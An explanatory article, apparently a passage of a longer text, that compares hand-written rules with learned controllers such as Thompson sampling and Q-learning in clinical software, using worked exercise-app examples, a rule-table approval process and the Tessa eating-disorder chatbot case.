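# Fixed Rules or Learned Controllers in Clinical Software: When Rules Are Preferable

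## Fixed rules, learned controllers and what each one adapts

Much clinical software only stores or displays information, but some also changes a treatment while it is under way. An insulin pump sets the next dose, a phone app decides whether to send a message this evening, and a rehabilitation program makes tomorrow's exercise harder. There are broadly two ways to build the part that makes these decisions. Clinicians and engineers can write the rules themselves, or an algorithm can learn from data which choices tend to lead to good results.

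A *fixed rule* is an instruction, written by people, that turns specified patient data into an action. It changes only when people rewrite it. A *learned controller* is software that chooses treatment actions using a method fitted to data, whether or not it keeps learning in use. A clinician can read a fixed rule and check it against a patient's record, but the rule is only as good as its authors' judgement. A learned controller can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down, but it is harder to test beforehand, and some designs have to try actions on patients to find out which ones work.

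### The loop

Adaptive clinical software works in a loop. It measures the patient, reaches a point where it can change something, chooses what to do, and observes the response, which feeds into the next measurement. In *Adaptive Elements in Internet-Delivered Psychological Treatment Systems*, Mukhiya, Wake and colleagues (2020) described adaptation as a similar cycle of collecting data, analysing it and acting on the result, whatever method is used to choose the action.

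The usual names for the parts come from machine learning but fit rules just as well. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines them for phone-based programs that offer support during daily life. One of its cases is Oralytics, which is meant to improve tooth-brushing in people at risk of dental disease and measures brushing with a sensor in an electric toothbrush. The *decision points*, the moments at which the software chooses, come twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushes. The *state* is the information the software uses to choose: time of day, recent brushing, how many prompts it has lately sent, and how much the person uses the app. The *action* is to send a prompt or not. The *reward* is the number that a learning algorithm is designed to maximize, and in Oralytics it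 depends on how many seconds the person brushes.

A *policy* is the full mapping from the information about a patient to the action. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, write it like this:

$$A_t \sim \pi_t(\,\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, S_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state at decision point $t$, $H_{t-1}$ is the history of earlier states, actions and rewards, and $A_t$ is the action. The policy $\pi_t$ gives each possible action a probability, and the software draws an action according to those probabilities. A set of fixed rules is also a policy, usually one that gives a single action a probability of 1. The subscript on $\pi_t$ means that the policy itself may change from one decision point to the next, and the designs below differ mainly in whether and how it does.

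*Reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from the rewards that follow actions. It requires *exploration*, which means choosing an action partly to learn its effect, even when another currently looks better. A computer can explore a racing game millions of times without harming anyone. Exploration with patients is more limited because, as Gazi and colleagues point out, a bad choice can harm people, burden them or make them delete the app. A fixed rule doesn't explore or need a reward. Its designers had some idea of a good outcome, but the rule doesn't use a numerical measure of that outcome when it runs.

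### Six sessions in an exercise app

An exercise app with levels 1 to 10 might use a fixed rule to set the level. The rule raises the level by one if the patient scores above 80% correct in two consecutive sessions at the same level, and lowers it by one if the patient scores below 50% in a single session. Otherwise the level stays the same.

Fixed rules in published systems change the difficulty when performance crosses a set threshold. *Protocol for visual-acoustic intervention with service delivery in-person and via telepractice* describes a speech-therapy trial in which software tallies the clinician's ratings after every ten attempts, then goes up a level at 80% or higher and down at 50% or lower, over 17 levels. *HemiBot* (Soldi, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot meant for stroke patients who fail to attend to one side of space. The user follows the robot's moving arm by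 pointing, and goes up a level when the mean session score exceeds 75 out of 100 and down when half the repetitions fail. The researchers have run it only with 16 healthy volunteers. *Continuous Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in a Visual Working Memory Game* (2023) uses thresholds of 90% and 70% in its rules. Commercial cognitive-training packages such as RehaCom and CogniPlus also move people through levels, and according to *Exploring the potential of artificial intelligence in individualized cognitive training*, the threshold in systems of this type is often 70%.

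The learning version of the app chooses levels by reward instead of thresholds. After each session it computes the reward by multiplying the level by the percentage correct, so 85% at level 4 earns 340 points. It tracks the average reward for every level the patient has tried and usually picks the level with the highest average. One time in five, at random, it explores instead by going one level above or below that level, with equal probability. Real algorithms are more refined but have the same parts.

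Now let the same patient start at level 4 under each version. The scores are invented.

| Session | Rule: level and score | What the rule does next | Learner: level and score | Reward | Why the learner chose this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 85% | Stays (one high score) | 4, 85% | 340 | Starting level |
| 2 | 4, 90% | Goes up (two high scores) | 5, 66% | 330 | Exploration |
| 3 | 5, 70% | Stays | 4, 92% | 368 | Best average, 340 against 330 |
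| 4 | 5, 84% | Stays (one high score) | 4, 90% | 360 | Best average, 354 against 330 |
| 5 | 5, 88% | Goes up (two high scores) | 5, 88% | 440 | Exploration |
| 6 | 6, 45% | Goes down (one low score) | 5, 90% | 450 | Best average, 385 against 356 |

For session 7, the rule gives level 5. The learner also gives level 5 unless it happens to explore, because level 5 now averages 407 points and level 4 averages 356.

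The rule and the learner diverge in session 2. After one session, level 4 is the only level with a recorded reward, so a learner that always chose the best level so far would stay there permanently. This learner explores instead and tries level 5 before the patient is ready, earning 330 points when level 4 would have earned 360. The weak score then counts against level 5 for two more sessions, even though the patient is scoring close to or above 90% at level 4. The rule makes its own mistake in session 6, when it responds to two good scores by moving the patient up to a level that is too hard. Because the numbers are invented, the example can only illustrate where each version's mistakes come from, not which version is better.

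The learner's choice also depends heavily on the reward. If the developer had used the plain percentage correct, without multiplying by the level, level 4 would average 89 and level 5 about 81 over the same six sessions. The learner would then return the patient to the easier exercise.

### The same record, a different level

If both versions receive an identical record for a hundred different patients, one session at level 4 with 85% correct, the rule keeps all hundred at level 4, and it will do the same next year. The learner keeps about 80 at level 4 and moves about ten to level 5 and ten to level 3, because its design includes a random draw. Oralytics and MiWaves, a program for young adults who want to cut down on cannabis, work similarly. Trella and colleagues explain that in both, the algorithm uses the person's state to set the probability of sending a prompt, then decides at random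 using that probability. Two people in the same state can therefore get different treatment on the same evening.

Even with exploration switched off, the difference can arise if the app pools the rewards of all its patients. In March the pooled average might be 350 for level 4 and 340 for level 5, so a patient with the record above gets level 4. By June, several hundred more sessions have raised the level 5 average to 365, and a new patient with exactly the same record gets level 5. A clinician can't find the reason for the change in the patient's own file, because it was caused by other patients' data.

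Without random draws or pooling, the learner is as repeatable as a hand-written rule, because the same sequence of levels and scores produces the same averages and therefore the same choice. A hand-written rule is itself repeatable only once all of it has been written down, including how many past scores it uses. In *Feasibility of Gamified EEG Neurofeedback Combined with Adaptive Working-Memory Training*, a pilot study with older adults, the published formula lowers the level after any score below 50%, but according to the accompanying text, the program lowered it only after two such scores in a row. After a single score below 50%, a programmer who followed the formula and one who followed the text would give the same patient different levels.

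### Two senses of adaptation and four designs

"Adaptive" can describe software that changes the treatment or software that changes how it chooses the treatment. The fixed rule in the table changes the treatment, moving the level from 4 to 5 to 6 and back as the patient's scores change, but its thresholds stay at 80% and 50% throughout the six sessions. The pooled learner also changes how it chooses the treatment, so it can give level 4 in March and level 5 in June for the same record. In the notation above, this is a change in the policy $\pi_t$, not only in the state that goes into it.

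Four designs differ in how the policy can change. With fixed rules, it changes when people rewrite the rule.

Developers fit a *locked model* to data and freeze it before release. For the exercise app, they might use last year's sessions from several thousand patients to fit a model that predicts the reward of each level from the last few scores. The level still changes with the patient's scores, but the same scores now lead to the same level in March and June. If the model draws the level at random, only the probabilities of each level stay the same. Gazi and colleagues give the example of a program that learned entirely in simulation, then beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo without learning further.

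A model updates in batches when developers refit it at intervals and deliberately release each new version. Between releases it behaves like a locked model. Gazi and colleagues describe how the old version can keep running while records up to a given date are analyzed, with the revised version replacing it later. People oversee the analysis and decide on the revisions.

In *continuous learning*, the software changes its own model while patients are using it. Oralytics updates its decision rules every week and MiWaves every day. Even the weekly updates count as continuous rather than batch learning because no person intervenes between the new data and the new policy, which matters more for safety than the interval does. Trella and colleagues give three reasons for wanting continuous learning: society shifts, the people who enrol change, and individuals may respond so differently that rules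 from an earlier group no longer fit.

An incident in the MiWaves trial shows that one kind of adaptation can continue without the other. The cloud computer ran out of memory during a daily update, and the algorithm crashed. After the restart, it chose prompts using the previous day's decision rules until the next update succeeded. For that day, the software still responded to what participants reported but did not learn from it.

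### Where each design is in use

Fixed rules are more common than learned controllers. Mukhiya and colleagues gathered 31 studies of internet-delivered psychological treatment up to January 2020, and 20 of them used rules. *Personalization strategies in digital mental health interventions* (Hornstein, Zantvoort and colleagues, 2023) examined 94 programs for depression and found 107 mechanisms that fit the program to the person. Of these, 51 used if-then rules, 3 used machine learning, and the rest left the choice to the user or the care provider. The three machine-learning cases were small, with 15, 17 and 126 people.

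The most useful count for distinguishing the designs comes from *Systematic review of dynamically tailored eHealth interventions* (Hietbrink, Lansink and colleagues, 2025), which covers lifestyle support in chronic disease and records changes in the support separately from changes in the decision rules. All 61 programs adapted the support to repeated measurements. The decision rules stayed the same throughout in 45 programs and could change over time in 9, while the other 7 gave too little information to tell. The rules came from expert knowledge or literature in 45 programs and from data in 8. In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, 19 of 37 studies used simple rules and 2 used reinforcement learning or another adaptive form of machine learning.

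*Personalization variables in digital mental health interventions for depression and anxiety* (Wanniarachchi, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It reviewed 67 studies of programs for young people and classified 20 as using machine learning and only 10 as using rules. The figure of 20 is probably too high for the present purpose, because three of those studies are of Thought Spot, an app that shows mental health services near the user's location, which requires no learned policy. The review classified another app, which picks its list of resources by the user's university, as rule-based.

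Learned controllers are easier to find in rehabilitation. *Machine learning-based adaptive personalization in virtual reality stroke rehabilitation* reviewed 25 studies, 8 of which used reinforcement learning to set difficulty as the patient played. The review covered only machine learning, so it cannot show how common the approach is in the field. Patients have used continuously learning programs mainly in trials such as Oralytics, with 79 participants, and MiWaves, with 122. Researchers can then use the trial data to revise the program for the next group, so the same program may learn continuously during a trial and also change in batches between trials.

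Locked models are often called machine learning, which suggests that they keep adapting. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* classifies all five programs it covers as machine learning, but none of them changed its decision rules over time. Four of the five use decision trees, which are branching sets of if-then questions.

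## The case for fixed rules

People who prefer fixed rules in clinical software usually cite predictability. In *Decision making in clinical practice*, an editorial comparing types of medical chatbot, Field (2026) writes that with rules every path a conversation can take is "known in advance, testable, and traceable". But "predictable" can mean three things, and some learned software is predictable in at least one of these senses.

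### Three meanings of "predictable"

Software is *repeatable* if the same input always gives the same output. It is *foreseeable* if a clinician can work out the output before seeing it, and *readable* if a clinician can find the reason for the output afterwards.

A hospital could test for each property. For repeatability, it would run the same record through the software in March and June and compare the actions. For foreseeability, it would give clinicians the record and the documentation without the output, and ask them to write down what the software will do. For readability, it would ask clinicians to name the reason for an action, then change that reason in the record. If the software lowered an exercise level because of moderate pain, it should stop doing so when the pain is changed to "none".

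A short fixed rule passes all three tests, while a locked neural network passes only the repeatability test, and only if it makes no random draws. The network's output depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, so nobody can calculate it by hand. Clinicians who use the network daily may learn to guess its usual outputs, but their guesses will be worst for unusual patients.

Developers often try to make a network readable by adding a second, simpler model that explains the first. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that an explanation which matches the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that a perfect match would make the network unnecessary. An explanation can also match the network's outputs while using different inputs. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal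 history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanatory model could match its predictions fairly well by using race, which the original model never used.

A short decision tree can pass all three tests even if an algorithm learned it from data. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, class decision trees as "simulatable", meaning that a person can carry out the model's steps. Rudin describes a list of three if-then rules that an algorithm learned from data to predict rearrest. The list uses only age and the number of past crimes, and it looks like something a person wrote from experience.

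Learned decision trees are sometimes harder to read than they look. According to *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), a path through a tree can contain conditions that make no difference to the result. A tree for an exercise app might include a check for pain but raise the level for every score above 80%, whatever the patient reports. A clinician reading that path would wrongly think pain affected the decision. A learned tree also can't show why a condition makes medical sense, whereas someone writing rules by hand can cite a guideline or trial for each line.

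### Approving a rule cell by cell

Foreseeability is most useful before release, because it lets a committee approve what the software will do and not just how well it did in a test. Suppose an exercise app chooses the next level from three inputs: the last score, the pain the patient reports and the number of days since the last session. The developers divide each input into four bands. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, or cells, and the rule assigns one action to each. These are the 16 cells for patients who last exercised one or two days ago:

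| Last score | No pain | Mild pain | Moderate pain | Severe pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Down one level | Down one level | Down one level | Stop, call clinician |
| 50–64% | Stay | Stay | Down one level | Stop, call clinician |
| 65–80% | Stay | Stay | Down one level | Stop, call clinician |
| Above 80% | Up one level | Stay | Stay | Stop, call clinician |

Three more tables of the same size cover longer gaps between sessions, bringing the total to 64 cells. At a minute per cell, the committee can read them all in just over an hour. Every complete record falls into one of these cells, so the committee has then approved every action the app can take. A computer can also compare the 96 pairs of cells that differ by one band of score or pain, and confirm that more pain or a lower score never leads to a harder exercise.

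If a physiotherapist thinks patients with mild pain and a score above 80% should go up a level, the developers can change that cell and leave the other 63 alone. Retraining a model to correct one output may change others. Missing data is also easy to handle. Adding a fifth band for "not recorded" to each input brings the total to 125 cells, and a single instruction can refer cases in all 61 cells with a missing input to a clinician.

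A committee can read every cell of a rule's table only if the rule is small. A rule with ten inputs, each divided into four bands, has 1,048,576 cells, which would take about two years to read at a minute each without a break. Some real rules are that large. *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care* describes software for German nursing homes with expert-written decision trees for 78 possible interventions, and most of its rules use between two and ten indicators. A committee would have to read the branches of such trees instead of the cells, and it could miss errors.

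The committee could also approve a locked neural network this way if the network used the same three inputs in the same bands. The developers would print its 64 outputs, and the app could then use the printed table instead of the network. This kind of approval depends on having few inputs and coarse bands, not on who or what filled in the cells. But coarse bands discard information, so a patient who scores 51% gets the same treatment as one who scores 64%.

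### Antibiotic advice and penicillin allergy

*A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) applies the case for rules to antibiotics that doctors must choose before the laboratory has identified the infection. Under this framework, the software may only recommend a class of antibiotic or explicitly abstain. It gives no ranking or confidence score.

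The software first checks that the record is complete and consistent. Clinical rules then pick out candidate antibiotics, and a separate set of rules determines whether the software may recommend any of them. The second set favours drugs that act on a narrow range of bacteria and blocks a broader drug unless there is an explicit justification. Because the two sets are separate, a hospital can update its clinical advice without changing the limits on what the software may recommend.

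The software abstains for one of five reasons and records which one applied:

- The record lacks required information.
- The patient has a risk that the rules can't assess.
- The inputs trigger rules that contradict each other.
- The case falls under a written exclusion.
- Some other uncertainty remains.

Gárate and colleagues treat abstaining in these situations as a correct result. Many predictive models instead return a number for any record in the right format, even if the training data included nobody like that patient. Developers can make a learned model abstain too, but they have to choose a method for detecting unfamiliar patients.

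In a fixed-rule system, every recommendation or abstention can be traced to the rules that produced it. *A Transparent Rule-Based Decision-Support Prototype for Diabetic Menu Planning and Meal-Combination Optimization* describes a program that prints, for each patient profile, the pathway it selected, the conditions that triggered that pathway and any warnings. When the data are insufficient to check a menu, the program flags the menu for clinical review instead of marking it as a pass.

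Developers test software built on the antibiotic framework by running a fixed set of invented cases. Each case tests one mechanism and has an expected result written in advance. One case might leave out a required item, and the software should abstain and give missing information as the reason. The developers count how many outputs match the expected results and record how often the software makes a recommendation and why it abstains. They can repeat the tests after every change without putting any patient at risk.

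These tests only show that the software follows its specification. If the same experts write the rules and the expected results, any mistaken belief they hold will be in both, and the software will still pass the tests. Gárate and colleagues used no patient data and do not claim that the framework improves prescribing.

They also say that rules suit decisions that must follow established guidelines and be open to audit, where a bad extrapolation would do more harm than a missing recommendation, and where experts are available to maintain the rules. They say learning may suit problems where covering as many patients as possible matters most, where there are large data sets of outcomes, or where the right policy is less well defined. Exercise difficulty is arguably less well defined in this way, since the published programs described earlier use thresholds anywhere from about 70% to 90% for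 making a task harder.

Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, make a more limited claim for rules. About one in ten hospital patients has a penicillin allergy on record, but fewer than one in ten of those records reflects a real, clinically significant allergy. PEN-FAST, a short scoring rule, identifies patients who can safely try a dose under supervision. In the research behind it, on more than 600 adults, fewer than 1% of the low-risk group reacted. Elkhalifa and colleagues accept that such rules are inflexible but consider them the reasonable benchmark. They think a new model is unlikely to be worth using unless it is at least as safe as the current rule and also improves something else, such as the number of patients staff can assess. Several of them helped develop a rule-based allergy app.

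The review also includes evidence for learned models. One neural network correctly classified 89.5% of truly allergic patients and 86.1% of the others, outperforming standard statistical methods on the same data. Whether it would match PEN-FAST on safety depends on how common real allergy is. If 100 of 1,000 patients with an allergy record are truly allergic, the model would clear about 785 people, of whom 1.3% would be allergic. If only 50 are, that share falls to 0.6%. PEN-FAST also has problems with new populations. In an Asian cohort, it still ruled out allergy well, but its overall ability to separate allergic from non-allergic patients was modest, at 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

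### How much accuracy simple rules lose

Supporters of simple rules argue that they often lose little accuracy, especially when data are scarce. If the loss were large, predictability would be a weak argument for using them.

One argument for fixed rules comes from psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, and in nearly all of them the formulas did at least as well. In 1979 Robyn Dawes, also a psychologist, showed that the exact weights in such formulas often matter little. If experts choose sensible inputs and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, a formula that weights them equally can predict nearly as well as one with weights fitted to data. Dawes's result is the better argument for hand-written rules, because Meehl's favours formulas over unaided judgement whether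 or not the formulas were learned.

A simplified calculation shows why scarce data favours them. Suppose that even the best linear formula has an average squared error of $\sigma^2$, because patients differ in ways the inputs don't capture. Fitting $p$ weights to data from $n$ patients adds roughly $\sigma^2 p/n$ to the error on new patients, because the weights also fit chance patterns. Weights chosen by experts add a constant error $b$ instead, which depends on how good the experts' choices were. The experts' formula is more accurate when

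$$b < \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, 20 inputs and $b = 0.05$, the break-even point is 400 patients. With 200 patients, fitting adds an error of 0.10, twice the error from the experts' weights. With 2,000, it adds 0.01, so the fitted formula is better.

Rudin extends the argument to machine learning, where she calls the idea of a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful, structured measurements, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. The three-rule list for rearrest was as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 items of information. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, and the larger gains came from understanding the results well enough to correct the data. *Interpretable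 Machine Learning* (2021) recounts her proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* describes a 2019 analysis in which machine learning had no advantage over logistic regression, a standard statistical method, across 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. The analysis compared only how well the models ranked patients by risk. Of the 71 studies behind it, 56 didn't report whether the predicted risks matched how often the outcomes occurred.

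Complex models trained on small datasets can perform much worse on new cases than on their training data. *Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients* trained models on about 235 people. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.999 on the training data but only 0.722 on new cases, where logistic regression did best. Other small studies don't settle which method is better. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* found scores of 0.881 for logistic regression and 0.885 for XGBoost, but with 78 patients it could have missed a real difference between the methods.

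Some evidence favors learned models over fixed rules. In *XNNTab* (2025), single decision trees scored 0.015 to 0.19 lower than XGBoost on all seven data sets, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the larger gaps would matter in practice. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* reports a pooled score of 0.891 for machine learning in predicting early death, compared with 0.70 to 0.82 for typical conventional risk scores, although the underlying studies had a high risk of bias.

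The scarce-data argument has become weaker. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested neural networks already trained on millions of simulated tables. The study compared them with a version of logistic regression designed for small samples, on simulated patients whose true risks were known. The predictions of one network, TabPFN-3.5, were about as close to the true risks as the regression's in 44 of the 48 main scenarios and closer in the other four, which had the least data, with 200 patients of whom only about six had the event. The calculation above assumes that a model learns everything from the local patients, but a pretrained network starts with information from elsewhere, much as an expert does.

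Most of these comparisons also compare one learned model with another. Logistic regression gets its weights from data, so its good results support simple models, not necessarily rules that clinicians write. Among these studies, *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) comes closest to testing hand-made scores, and the learned scores did better. It used an algorithm to learn short points-based scores from intensive-care data. These predicted death better than two existing scores, OASIS and SAPS II, and about as well as black-box models. All of this research concerns prediction, but a controller has to choose treatments. A model can accurately predict who will do badly without showing which action would help.

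### The Tessa chatbot

Supporters of rules often cite Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders in women aged 18 to 30. Researchers wrote its eight main conversations, on topics such as media images, exercise and critical comments. Tessa asked a question, the user typed an answer, and Tessa sent a prewritten reply. An algorithm also classified answers as positive, negative or unclear, so the designers called Tessa a hybrid.

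The scripts made serious mistakes at first. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, report that when the chatbot asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one said it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. The chatbot praised her for recognizing a moment of confidence. Another user wrote that she was only hurting herself with negative conversations about her body, and the words "hurting myself" triggered questions about suicide. That reply was repeatable and its cause was easy to find, but the designers hadn't foreseen it.

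The researchers could correct these mistakes because people had written the replies. Over six months, they reviewed 52,129 user comments, which took at most 60 hours of reading. They replaced much of the automatic praise with neutral wording. After making many of these changes, they checked another 26,305 lines of comments and found only a few minor errors. They didn't test whether the changes made the program more effective.

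A clinical trial found the chatbot Tessa effective. In February 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, began offering it on its website, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the AI Incident Database republished as *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Later that year Cass, which ran the software, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to compose new replies. Cass said its contract covered the change, but NEDA said that nobody had told it and that it would not have agreed.

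In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This is common diet advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The psychologist Alexis Conason got similar replies, according to Fortune (2023). NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its answers carried disclaimers.

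The strongest argument for rules is that the earlier safety work didn't apply to the new feature. The trial and the six months of review covered replies that people had written, and nobody could have checked the diet advice in the same way because the software composed it on the spot. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, likewise warn against assuming that results from a rule-based chatbot will hold for an AI one. They also argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based, and blame its early inappropriate replies on that. But Chan and colleagues' account suggests that the misplaced praise, at least, came from the scripts, and that the algorithm that judged the tone of answers was part of the solution.

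Tessa is weaker evidence that scripts are safe. In October 2022 another eating-disorder specialist complained that the chatbot had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones such as chips. Rauws said this text was scripted, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original research team, said her team hadn't written it. If both are right, someone outside her team added a harmful line to the script, so fixed rules also need limits on who can change them.

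Rule-based chatbots are still used for eating disorders. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction among respondents to a survey about one of them. In mental health more widely, however, developers have been moving to generative AI. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites the 2025 closure of Woebot, a pioneering therapy chatbot that appears to have still relied on scripts. It also cites an early evaluation in which widely used language models responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts.

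## The case for learned controllers

A fixed rule can be wrong for many patients even after a committee has checked every line of it. Supporters of learned controllers think this is common, because people respond differently to the same treatment, while a rule assigns the same action to everyone with the same record. They also expect a fixed rule to get worse as patients and treatments change.

### Two patients with the same record

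In early trials of phone-based support, researchers used clinical knowledge to set the rules at the start. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sense2Stop, a trial for people quitting smoking. Participants got reminders to practise stress-reduction exercises, some when wearable sensors classified them as stressed and some when the sensors didn't. A trial like this can show whether reminders at stressful moments help on average, which is useful for future patients. In newer trials, researchers also try to help the current participants, by using each person's past responses to choose what that person gets next.

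Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, put the differences between patients into an equation. For an app that can recommend a single activity each day, it looks like this:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + c d_t + w_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the patient's capacity to engage with treatment on day $t$, and $a$ is the share of it that carries over to the next day. The app either recommends the activity ($u_t = 1$) or doesn't ($u_t = 0$), and the patient either does it ($d_t = 1$) or doesn't ($d_t = 0$). The effect of recommending the activity is $b$, the effect of doing it is $c$, and $w_t$ is random variation. Patients are more likely to do what the app recommends when their capacity is higher.

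Two invented patients both have $a = 0.8$ and a starting capacity of 0, at which each would do half of what the app asks. Nothing in their records distinguishes them on the first day. The first slightly dislikes being asked ($b = -0.1$), but doing the activity builds a habit ($c = 0.3$). The second finds the requests more of a burden ($b = -0.2$) and the activity tiring ($c = -0.1$). If the app asks every day, the first patient ends up doing about 60% of the activities and the second about 25%.

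A rule can respond to this difference once it appears, for example by asking less often after three missed activities. But its designers have to decide in advance which signs matter and how to respond. A learned controller can estimate $b$ and $c$ for each patient and plan accordingly.

Pulick and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated patients, using data from a trial that encouraged office workers to sit less. Simple methods were good enough for some types of patient, but other types gained a lot from planning ahead. In the worst cases, the algorithm's average *regret*, the reward lost compared with the best possible policy, was a half to a third of the next-best method's. The test favoured the algorithm because the simulated patients followed the same kind of equation that it assumes.

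### Rules that go out of date

Gazi and colleagues point out that the relationship between an action and its result can change within a few years. A rule that sends walking prompts at 5 p.m. might work well for commuters but badly once they start working from home. A treatment can also become less effective for one person over time, for example when they get used to a notification and stop reading it.

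This is a good argument for updating the software, but not necessarily for using a learned controller. A locked model goes out of date just as a rule does, and clinicians can rewrite a rule every year. Continuous learning has an advantage when changes come faster than people can notice and correct for them, or when they differ from patient to patient. But it can adapt only to changes that show up in the reward.

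### Thompson sampling with two messages

Thompson sampling is the most common learning method in trials of digital support, according to Gonzalez and colleagues. It explores a lot when there is little evidence and less as evidence accumulates.

Suppose an app can send one of two messages encouraging a walk. Message A has worked 6 times in 10 and message B 3 times in 10. The algorithm starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the plausible success rates follow a Beta($s+1$, $f+1$) distribution, whose height at a rate $p$ is proportional to $p^s(1-p)^f$. That gives Beta(7,5) for A, with a mean of 0.58, and Beta(4,8) for B, with a mean of 0.33.

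At the next decision point, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. It draws a random success rate from each distribution, say 0.51 for A and 0.38 for B.
2. It sends the message with the higher draw, in this case A.
3. It records whether the person went for a walk.
4. It updates the distribution for A, to Beta(8,5) if the message worked and Beta(7,6) if it didn't. The distribution for B stays the same.

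B still gets the higher draw, and is sent, at about one decision point in ten. This makes sense because ten attempts with each message are too few to rule out that B is better. If A had worked 60 times in 100 and B 30 times in 100, B would get the higher draw less than once in 10,000 decisions. The simple learner in the exercise app, by contrast, kept exploring in one session out of five however much data it had.

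Real controllers also consider the person's situation. Gonzalez and colleagues designed one for LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. When the phone detects that someone has arrived at a restaurant or grocery store, the controller sets the probability of sending a notification based on information such as the time of day, the weather and whether the person has opened the app in the past week.

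The phone can't detect what people eat, so the reward is whether they open the app within 30 minutes. Gonzalez and colleagues recognize that this reward could become misleading late in the trial. Someone who has learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need the app, and the algorithm would then send fewer reminders than the researchers want. They accepted the risk because people also tire of notifications.

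### Q-learning and delayed effects

The version of Thompson sampling above considers only the immediate reward. That can be a mistake if an action affects the patient's condition later, as when a hard exercise session earns a good score but leaves the patient exhausted. *Q-learning* is a method that takes later rewards into account. For every state $s$ and action $a$, it stores a value $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each decision it updates the value:

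$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

- $r$ is the reward that followed the action.
- $s'$ is the next state, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest value of any action available there.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets how much later rewards count.
- $\alpha$, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

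The bracket contains the difference between what the latest experience suggests the action is worth and what the software previously estimated.

Suppose an exercise app offers easy and hard sessions, and both currently have a value of 200 for a patient who is fresh. An easy session usually earns 20 points. The patient does a hard session and earns 30, but is tired afterwards, and the best action for a tired patient has a value of only 150. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the new value of a hard session is

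$$200 + 0.1\,(30 + 0.9 \times 150 - 200) = 196.5$$

The value has fallen even though the session earned more points than usual. An easy session that earned 20 points and left the patient fresh would have kept its value of 200, because $20 + 0.9 \times 200 = 200$, so the app now rates the easy session slightly higher. With $\gamma = 0$, it would have counted only today's points and rated the hard session higher.

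Gazi and colleagues explain that the software in effect looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ decisions ahead, which is ten decisions when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Choosing $\gamma$ is hard, and in *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes*, Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie (2026) note that mobile health researchers have little guidance on it. They also argue that clinicians often care more about a distant outcome, such as drug use after six months, than about drug use the next day.

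Basic Q-learning also needs a lot of data. The exercise rule the committee approved had 64 cells. With three possible actions in each cell (up, stay or down), the software would have to learn 192 values. One patient exercising daily would need more than six months to try every combination even once. Developers therefore combine data from many patients, or use a model that applies what it learns in one state to similar states.

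### When learning pays

A learned controller makes some choices before it has much data, so it has to perform better later to make up for its early mistakes. How long that takes depends on a few quantities. The figures below are illustrative.

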